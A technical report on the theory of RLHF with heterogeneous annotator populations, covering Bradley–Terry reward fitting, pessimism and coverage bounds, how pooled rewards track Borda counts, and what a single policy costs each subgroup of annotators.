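# Learning guarantees for RLHF when annotators form a heterogeneous population

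## Reward learning from a mixed population of annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A statistical model fitted to these comparisons gives any answer a numerical score, called the reward, and further training moves the language model towards answers with a high reward. Annotators often want different things. One may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, and they can disagree much more deeply on political or moral questions. Developers still usually fit one reward to everyone's comparisons, as if all annotators had the same preferences.

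A learning guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far a trained model can fall short of the best one, given the amount and kind of data. Such theorems are well developed for annotators who share a single reward. They are harder to obtain when the population divides into groups with different rewards, and some results in that setting are proofs that no method can succeed.

### The RLHF pipeline

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline from a statistician's point of view. Developers first train a pretrained language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of generated answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language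 model so that its answers receive higher rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with a single fit, but implicitly optimises the same objective.

In the theory, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a given a prompt x. Most of the analysis treats a whole response as one action and each prompt as a separate problem, a setting known as a contextual bandit. Developers typically build the reward model r(x,a) from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. If they train only that layer, the reward is linear: r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) contains the d features the network computes and θ contains their weights. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, d is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

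### The Bradley–Terry model and its fit

Comparisons reveal rewards only indirectly, so the fit needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. The chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Some authors multiply the gap by an inverse temperature β, which is large for a careful annotator and close to zero for one who clicks at random. In this report, β is 1 unless it appears in the formula.

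The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. With m candidate responses, the model describes m(m−1)/2 preference rates using m−1 free parameters, so for 10 responses it describes 45 rates using 9 parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the drawback of using so few parameters is that the model always implies a consistent ranking and cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

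Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that makes the recorded answers most probable. This θ minimises the sum of −log σ(θ·(φ(x,winner) − φ(x,loser))) over all comparisons. For a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, so each comparison gives information about θ only along the direction in which the features of its two responses differ.

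### From the reward to the policy

Maximising the fitted reward without restraint invites trouble, because the policy can drift towards responses where the reward model is wrong. The usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this step:

average of r(x,a) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

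This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, let Z be the sum of π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/λ) over all responses, and let

π⋆(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/λ) / Z.

The objective equals λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π⋆. The best policy, π⋆, is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

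Because of the exponential, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its odds by 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor errors in the reward can grow in this way once training optimises against it.

### What theory guarantees for a single reward

The reference result for one shared reward is due to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is linear in d known features, and that features and weights are bounded. The data are fixed in advance, which makes the problem "offline". Take one annotator who answers n comparisons; N annotators with identical rewards come to the same thing with Nn in place of n. Suboptimality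 here means the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one, with no KL term. Zhu and colleagues construct a policy whose suboptimality is, with high probability, at most of order

(1/γ) · √(d/n) · C.

The coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses. It is the length of G^(−1/2)v, where G is the d × d average of the outer products of the feature differences in the data, and v is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. C is large when v points in a direction that few comparisons cover. Since only feature differences matter, we can subtract a common reference vector from all the features before computing C, and a good choice of that vector can make C considerably smaller.

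The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the bounds allow. (The paper's lemma states a milder exponent than its proof gives, and this report uses the proof's version.) If gaps never exceed 2, 1/γ is about 9.5. If they can reach 6, it is about 405, because near-certain answers give almost no information about the gap's size. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With more than six features and enough data, no method can beat a constant times C·√(d/n) on every problem with coverage coefficient at most C. This matches the upper bound's dependence on d, n and C, but does not include its factor of 1/γ.

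Real reward models fit these assumptions loosely, because developers normally train the features too. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. Even in the linear case, with d = 4,096, reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 takes about 410,000 comparisons, before γ and C enlarge the result.

### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism reaches this bound, but maximum likelihood alone does not. Instead of choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward, pessimism chooses the one with the best value under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four responses and two features that matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. The data contain n−1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, one comparison of a₂ with a₃, and none involving the best response, a₄.

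| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 | about √n |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n | √n |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | about 1 |

The estimate of the first weight depends on a single answer. With probability 27%, the annotator prefers a₂ to a₃, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weight is then positive. In that case, a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 in reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, if the added data are of the same kind.

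Pessimism subtracts from each response a penalty proportional to its coverage coefficient divided by √n. For a₁ and a₂ this penalty never shrinks. Nobody compared a₄ with anything, but its penalty goes to zero because a₁ and a₂ differ by exactly the feature that separates a₄ from a₃. So how often a response appears in the data doesn't determine how well it is covered. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, with n from 10 to 500, the pessimistic policy's loss vanished while the plain policy kept failing.

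The proof shows why coverage of the best policy is enough. With high probability, the true reward lies in the set of rewards consistent with the data. When it does, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is at least the best policy's, because the method maximises pessimistic value. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values, so the guarantee does not require good knowledge of other responses.

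A response with no ratings is penalized much more when it shares no features with rated ones. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study an algorithm that estimates each response's reward separately from noisy numerical ratings, with true rewards between 0 and 1. It gives an unrated response an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its pessimistic reward is −1. With three responses and 95% confidence, a response that averages 0.6 over 1,000 ratings has a pessimistic reward of 0.46, and one with the same average over 100 ratings has 0.16. At λ = 0.5, the resulting policy cuts the odds of the unrated response against the one with 1,000 ratings to about 5% of their value under the reference policy.

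In this setting, coverage reduces to C, the largest ratio π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), where π_ref also generated the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, C cannot exceed e^(1/λ), so a strong KL penalty is enough to limit the coverage problem. When performance includes the KL term, the error can also fall faster than 1/√n. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that under pessimism the loss is at most 1/λ times the average squared error of the reward on the best policy's responses, and squared errors shrink like 1/n. They extend the analysis from ratings to Bradley–Terry comparisons. For one prompt and m responses, Ji and colleagues find a rate of mC/(λn) when λ is above roughly √(mC/n), and √(mC/n) when λ is smaller, and prove that neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The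 faster rate is consistent with the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues because it applies to the gap from a less ambitious target, the best policy that also stays near the reference.

### A population of types

All of these guarantees assume one reward. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying view that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of a common truth. A mild departure from this view keeps the common reward but gives each annotator a personal β, so that people differ in reliability and agree on what is better. This section considers a stronger departure, in which the population consists of K annotator types. Everyone of type u has the same reward function r_u, and type u makes up a share w_u of the population, with the shares adding up to 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same set-up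 and gives each type a Bradley–Terry model with its own linear reward.

If annotators of every type see the same mix of prompts and pairs, the preference rate in the pooled data is the weighted average of the types' logistic curves:

P(a ≻ b | x) = Σ_u w_u · σ(r_u(x,a) − r_u(x,b)).

Suppose that 60% of annotators value a over b by a reward difference of 1, that the other 40% value b over a by 3, and that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model. The two types then choose a with probability 73% and 5%, which gives a pooled rate of 46%. An average of logistic curves is in general not a logistic curve in a single reward difference, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices is misspecified, meaning that no reward function in the model reproduces all the choice rates. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

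How much anyone can do about this depends on what information the data include about the annotators. Anonymous data contain only comparisons, so a mixed population that chooses a over b 46% of the time cannot be distinguished from a uniform population with a slight preference for b. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only these preference rates as input.

Linked data also record which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose each annotator in the example judges two pairs with the same reward gaps. Across the two types, 32% of annotators choose a both times, compared with 21% if the two answers were independent. This excess is evidence of distinct types. Measuring it requires at least two comparisons per person, so annotator identities add nothing when n = 1.

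Labelled data include each annotator's type, or a group such as a country or an age band, so one can estimate the 73% and the 5% separately. A group label helps only to the extent that people in the group share a reward.

### Three goals

Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding what to estimate. The example shows how much the possible targets can differ. Ignoring the KL term, suppose the policy must choose between a and b for this prompt.

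A policy that maximizes average reward always answers b, since a's average advantage over b is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The first type is the majority and prefers a, but less strongly than the minority prefers b. Its subgroup gap, the difference in its own reward between its best policy and this one, is 1.

Someone who wants a tolerable result for every group will instead try to keep the largest subgroup gap small. Answering a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4 gives each type an expected loss of 0.75. This lowers the worst-off type's loss but raises the average loss from 0.6 to 0.75.

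A separate policy for each person gives each type its preferred response without making anyone worse off, provided that the system can identify the user and has learned that person's reward.

The average also depends on the convention of setting β to 1 for everyone. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, so this convention makes a type that answers more consistently look like one with stronger preferences. Adding up rewards across types then gives that type more weight, as if its preferences were stronger.

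### The order of the decisions

The data holder first has to decide whether pooling is acceptable, which depends on what the pooled reward converges to and how much each subgroup must lose under a single policy. If the loss is too large, the next question is whether the annotator types can be identified from the comparisons at all, and what is still possible when each annotator gave only one. With more comparisons per person, the data holder can either sort annotators into groups or fit personal rewards on a shared representation, a small set of features common to everyone. Coverage then has to be checked again, because data that cover one group's best responses may miss another's.

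A developer who has learned separate rewards but can release only one model still has to choose a rule for combining them, or else train the policy from comparisons without reward models. Once annotators know that their answers will be combined by such a rule, some may have reason to misreport.

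## What a single pooled reward learns

When a developer fits one Bradley–Terry reward to a mixed population's comparisons, the fit converges with enough data, whether or not the annotators agree. Under idealised conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by how often they beat the other responses in the data. That ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward, and it can change when the developer samples different pairs.

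### Why a mixture breaks the model

The log-odds of a preference rate p are log(p/(1−p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal r(a) − r(b). Reward differences add up along a chain, so

log-odds(a over c) = log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c).

Averaging over types generally breaks this relation. Take two types of equal size. The first values a over b by 2 and b over c by 2. For the second, both differences are −1, so its ranking is reversed. On each adjacent pair, the first type chooses the earlier letter 88.1% of the time and the second 26.9%, which gives a pooled rate of 57.5% and log-odds of 0.30. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both adjacent pairs must therefore give a over c log-odds of 0.60, or a rate of 64.6%. The true pooled rate is the average of 98.2% and 11.9%, which is 55.1%. The two rates differ because the logistic function is curved.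 Doubling the first type's gap raises its rate by 10 percentage points, while doubling the second type's gap lowers its rate by 15.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use an equivalent test on cycles to prove that mixtures can fall outside the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the product of the rates at which annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a must equal the product for the reverse cycle. In their counterexample, two equally common types have rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), and the products are 4.78% and 4.91%. These types rank the three responses identically and differ only in how much they like the last one, so a pooled reward can be misspecified even when everyone agrees on which answer is better.

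A perfect fit is also possible when people disagree completely. If two equally large types of annotator have opposite rewards, each response in a pair wins 50% of the time, and a constant reward reproduces that. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the data follow a Bradley–Terry model if and only if the odds on every compared pair have the form h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h. A developer can guarantee this by drawing the winning and losing responses independently, for instance from a "good" and a "bad" generator. The fitted reward is then the log of how many times more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a response, so it describes the generators and may have little to do with any annotator.

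### The closest fit depends on the pairs

Maximum likelihood still yields a reward when none reproduces all the rates. With unlimited data, a pair with true rate p and fitted rate p̂ contributes on average −p log p̂ − (1−p) log(1−p̂) to the loss. This equals the entropy of p, which does not depend on the fit, plus the KL divergence between a coin with bias p and a coin with bias p̂. Pukdee and colleagues add this up over the dataset and find that the fit minimises the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

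If the model is correctly specified, the divergence can be zero on every compared pair, so the weights don't affect the fit. If the model is misspecified, the weights determine which rates the fit gets wrong. The chain example gives the following results with unlimited data.

| Pairs in the data | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pooled rate | 57.5% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| Fit to a–b and b–c only | 57.5% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
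| Fit to all three pairs equally | 54.2% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| Fit to a–b and a–c only | 57.5% | 47.5% | 55.1% |

In the last row, the fitted reward ranks c above b, even though most annotators would choose b over c and b's average reward is 0.5 higher. That dataset has no direct comparisons of b with c, and collecting more comparisons of a with b and of a with c would not correct the order.

### The Borda count

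*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that, for a common way of sampling pairs, RLHF on mixed data learns a pooled reward that ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count rises with the number of rivals each voter ranks below them. Here it is the average chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from the data distribution.

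The derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from a distribution q. Write P(a ≻ b) for the pooled rate, and count a response paired with itself as a tie. With unlimited data the loss is

L(r) = −Σ_a Σ_b q(a) q(b) P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Its derivative with respect to r(a) is

q(a) · Σ_b q(b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b)].

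At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

Σ_b q(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b q(b) P(a ≻ b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, because the sum over b depends on a only through r(a). A response therefore has a higher pooled reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The fit reproduces each response's overall win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo's work on the original model.

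The result requires unlimited data, a separate and unrestricted reward for each response, and a loss with a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it for uniformly sampled pairs and annotators who make no errors, and show that a small penalty on squared rewards guarantees a unique solution. The argument doesn't depend on where P comes from, so it also covers annotator types whose choices follow the logistic curve.

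The theorem also assumes that both responses come from the same distribution. This fails in the last row of the table, where b and c are never compared and the fitted order differs from the Borda order that uniform sampling would give. The theorem doesn't cover a linear reward with d weights either. Its d equations match feature-weighted averages of the win rates, which may not determine each response's win rate when there are fewer weights than responses. For a large reward model trained on sparse comparisons, the Borda count is best treated as an approximation.

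Training against the pooled reward with a KL penalty makes responses with higher Borda counts gain more probability relative to the reference policy. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for Direct Preference Optimization.

The size of the shift depends on λ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that with two responses, the trained policy chooses a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · p^(1/λ), where p is the share of choices that favour a. If the reference policy is indifferent and λ is 0.1, a response favoured in 80% of choices is chosen with 99.9999% probability. The paper reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1.

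### Borda count against average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite the Borda count, for uniform sampling and annotators without errors, as a response's percentile rank in each type's ordering, averaged over the types. An annotator's top response therefore gets the same credit whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to everything else. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so responses that mention it get a lower pooled reward, even though the information matters a great deal to the minority.

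Ignoring the intensity of preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, though the classic objection to the rule is that it rewards bland responses.

The Borda count can also disagree with majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct three responses with average rewards of 6, 2.8 and 2. The first beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. With ties counted as half, the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so pooling ranks the second response highest. The first response is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure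 to select a Condorcet winner among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda. Many developers replace the individual answers for each pair with their majority vote before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win and would put the first response on top here.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling recovers the order of average rewards when annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, subject to a mild condition on that distribution. A population with a few types that disagree cannot meet these conditions. Independent deviations on m responses produce at least 2^m combinations, so 10 responses would require at least 1,024 types. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so pooling may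 still recover the order when they fail.

Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries in which the orders do differ. The three types are equally common.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary comes first in the pooled ranking even though it has the lowest average reward and the only type that ranks it first does so by a small margin. Types 1 and 3 choose it over the short summary 73% of the time and type 2 does so 5% of the time, which gives a pooled rate of 50.3%. By symmetry, the pooled rate against the long summary is also 50.3%.

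A Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choice rates in this example exactly, because the short and long summaries tie with each other and lose to the medium one by the same margin. Sampling the pairs differently would therefore not change the fitted reward. The pooled reward still orders the responses differently from the average reward, so the difference does not depend on misspecification.

However, the medium summary's pooled reward exceeds the others by only 0.013. With a uniform reference policy and λ = 0.1, the trained policy would choose it 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a policy trained on the average reward. Pooling here mostly makes the policy choose the three lengths about equally often. At λ = 0.01, the same gap raises the medium summary's share to 64%.

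### Changing the ranking by changing the sample

The Borda count depends on q, the distribution of responses in the data, so the same annotator preferences can produce different rankings when q changes. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of annotator and three responses, a, b and c. Type 1 gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type 2 gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4.

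The pooled annotators choose b over a in 50.2% of comparisons, a over c in 57.5%, and b over c in 52.0%. Comparisons with c therefore help a more than b, although c is nobody's first choice. If a and b are equally common in the data, b ranks first as long as c makes up less than 3.7% of the sampled responses, and a ranks first above that share. Shirali and colleagues demonstrate the change by moving c's share from 2% to 4%.

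In this population, the majority in every pair favours the response with the higher average reward. This always happens with two equally common types, because σ(x) + σ(y) exceeds 1 exactly when x + y is positive. The Borda count reverses the order because it adds up the sizes of the majorities. Changing the annotators' consistency can also change the order. With uniform sampling, a ranks first when β is 1 and b ranks first when β is 0.5, although the average rewards stay the same.

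This kind of dependence is hard to avoid with language models. Halpern and colleagues note that sampled responses often include many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of paraphrases reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. In the example above, generating c twice as often could determine whether a or b came first. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to merge.

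### Evidence from surveys

To see whether this matters outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. They divided respondents into Republican-leaning (45%), Democratic-leaning (48%) and neither (7%), and treated each group as a type. They estimated each group's rewards by assuming that the share of the group choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of that answer's reward.

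With uniform sampling, "not too likely" has the highest Borda count, although each group ranks it only second or third. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. It is the top choice of the Republican-leaning group and the second choice of those with no leaning. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to other answers changes the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues chose this question because it shows the problem clearly. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the winner in 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures come from searching for the smallest change that would alter the ranking, so they measure how fragile a ranking can be, not how often ordinary data collection would alter it.

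For most of the survey questions, the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues suggest that this is because the political groups often gave similar answers. Respondents also picked one answer from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the researchers calculated the pairwise rates from their model. Dividing the respondents differently could show more or less disagreement.

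An experiment with a language model suggests the error is of similar size. Shirali and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses and simulated three equally common types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses respectively. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 160,800 comparisons, each labelled by a randomly chosen type. Over five runs, the pooled reward ordered 89.6% of the test pairs the same way as the average reward. Real preferences depend on much more than length, so this figure may not hold for other data.

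### A compromise that pooling finds

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, motivate learning separate rewards with an example in which pooling appears to fail completely. Half of the population gives options A, C and B rewards of 1, 1 − ε and 0. The other half gives B, C and A the same three rewards. C is a good compromise when ε is small, since its average reward is 1 − ε, compared with 1/2 for A and B. (The paper's text recommends "option B" at this point, but only C earns the average it states.)

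Zhong and colleagues argue that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three options. This is true if annotators never make errors, because they split evenly on all three pairs. The pooled reward is then constant, and a policy that chooses uniformly earns an average of (2 − ε)/3, which is below 2/3.

But the example fails under the paper's own model of choice, which is logistic. With ε = 0.1, annotators in the first half are nearly indifferent between A and C and choose C 47.5% of the time, while those in the second half strongly prefer C and choose it 71.1% of the time. The pooled rate for C over A is 59.3%, and the rate for C over B is the same. A single reward fits these rates exactly and puts C 0.38 above the other two, close to the true difference of 0.4 in average reward. With a uniform reference policy and λ = 0.1, the policy trained on the pooled reward chooses C 95.6% of the time,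 compared with 96.5% for a policy trained on the true average.

This is another case of two equally common types, so the pooled order agrees with the average reward for every ε between 0 and 1. Pooling works here because annotators' error rates depend on how strongly they feel, so someone who barely prefers A to C will often choose C. This information about strength disappears as annotators become more consistent. If β is 50 and the rewards stay the same, C beats A only 50.3% of the time, and finding the compromise would take far more data. The example therefore supports separate rewards when annotators' answers are nearly deterministic, but gives little reason for them when choices are as noisy as the standard model assumes.

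### Detecting hidden variation

Someone with only anonymous comparisons may want to know whether the pooled reward conceals disagreement. For this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's answer but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's type.

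In one version of the method, the reward of response a follows a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and variance τ²(a). The predicted chance that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(τ²(a) + τ²(b))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values, 10 in the language-model experiments. Developers train both by maximum likelihood on ordinary comparisons. A response with a large variance has less extreme win rates than its mean would suggest, because it sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats excellent ones.

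For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the variance of the mean rewards divided by the sum of that variance and the average τ². A value near 1 indicates that the responses explain most of the variation in reward, and a low value suggests hidden context.

The first test of distributional preference learning used artificial data in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a response at a. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the average value is still a. The Borda count drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The ordinary reward followed the Borda count and scored responses above this point lower, while distributional preference learning gave them a high variance.

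A larger test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The hidden context was the criterion behind each label. In the original data the criterion could be inferred from the prompts, so GPT-3.5 relabeled a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Reward models based on Llama-2-7B were then trained. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² fell when the criteria were mixed, but the values differ so much between versions on the same data that there is no universal threshold for a worrying r².

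The researchers also examined jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. As a cautious alternative to the mean, they scored each response by the 1% quantile of its predicted reward distribution, the value its reward would exceed 99% of the time.

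| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

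Both versions that predict a distribution did worse than the ordinary reward when scored by their means, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring, which penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. The normal version's improvement over the ordinary reward amounts to about nine of the 187 pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so the experiment does not show how much the method would reduce harmful answers in practice.

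The method draws the rewards of the two responses independently, but the same annotator judges both, and someone who likes one long answer will probably like the other. The predicted distributions therefore do not reveal the annotator types or their shares. They also cannot separate disagreement from carelessness, because the two can produce identical anonymous data.

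## What one policy costs each subgroup

Under the KL-regularised objective, a type's subgroup gap has an exact formula, so a developer who knows the types' rewards can calculate what each type loses under a single policy. The formula also separates the loss caused by fitting one reward to pooled data from the loss caused by giving everyone the same policy, which are easy to confuse.

### A formula for the subgroup gap

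Replace the pooled reward in the training objective with type u's own reward:

J_u(π) = average of r_u(x,a) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let π_u⋆ be the policy that maximises J_u. For one prompt, the same rearrangement that gave the exact solution for a single reward gives

J_u(π) = λ log Z_u − λ · KL(π ‖ π_u⋆),

where Z_u is the earlier sum Z computed with r_u. The divergence is zero at π = π_u⋆, so

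J_u(π_u⋆) − J_u(π) = λ · KL(π ‖ π_u⋆).

The left-hand side is type u's subgroup gap, with the KL penalty now included in the value of a policy. With multiple prompts, both sides are averaged over prompts. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity for a single reward. The proof does not depend on how π was obtained, so it also covers a policy trained on other people's preferences or on too little data.

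Because of how the divergence weighs mismatches, a type loses most when a policy often gives responses that the type's own best policy would almost never give. If a type's best policy gives two answers equally often, the type loses only 0.69λ under a policy that always gives the same one. Now suppose the type's best policy gives one response once in 1,000 times and another the rest of the time. Under a policy that gives each response half the time, the type loses 2.76λ.

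### Two types with opposite preferences

Take one prompt with two responses, a uniform reference policy and λ = 1. For 80% of annotators, a is worth 2 more than b, and for the other 20% it is worth 2 less. The majority chooses a 88.1% of the time and the minority 11.9%, so the pooled rate is

0.8 × 88.1% + 0.2 × 11.9% = 72.8%.

A pooled reward difference of 0.99 reproduces this rate. With these settings, the trained policy also produces response *a* with probability 72.8%. Each type's own best policy matches that type's choice rate, so the identity gives every gap.

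| Policy | Chance of a | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's own best | 88.1% | 0 | 1.523 | 0.305 |
| Best for average reward | 76.9% | 0.049 | 1.123 | 0.264 |
| Trained on pooled reward | 72.8% | 0.085 | 0.999 | 0.268 |
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Minority's own best | 11.9% | 1.523 | 0 | 1.219 |

The minority loses almost 12 times as much as the majority under the pooled policy. Training more than doubled the minority's gap, so the minority would have been better off if the developer had kept the reference policy.

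More data would not help. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the pooled rate is 1.4 percentage points, so the minority's gap is within about 0.04 of its limit of 1.00, and further comparisons only bring it closer.

The pooled reward fits the data perfectly, so misspecification cannot explain the loss either. It fits the population's overall choice rate, which differs from the choice rate of every person in it. *MiCRo* (2025) proves more generally that on a mixture of Bradley–Terry types, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no richer class of reward functions can remove.

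Each subgroup's gap depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the pooled policy outputs *a* with probability 99.995%, so the minority's gap is 2.00, its entire reward difference, while the majority's is below 0.0001. Developers often set λ at or below 0.1, so the result can be more one-sided than in the example at λ = 1.

### The limit for any single policy

No single policy can bring both gaps below 0.434, because giving response a more than half the time raises the minority's gap above that value, and giving it less than half the time does the same to the majority's. At λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.93.

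A similar limit applies to any two types u and v and any number of responses. The larger of their gaps is at least the average of the two, and the smallest possible value of that average is

−λ log S, where S = Σ_a √(π_u⋆(a|x) · π_v⋆(a|x)).

The overlap S is 1 when the two types want the same policy and approaches 0 when their best policies share no responses. In the example, S is 0.648, which again gives 0.434. This limit doesn't depend on the population shares or the data, so it applies even to a developer who knows both rewards perfectly.

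The average gap across the population has a useful decomposition. Let π_avg⋆ be the best policy for the average reward. For any π,

Σ_u w_u · (gap of u) = λ · KL(π ‖ π_avg⋆) + a constant that does not depend on π.

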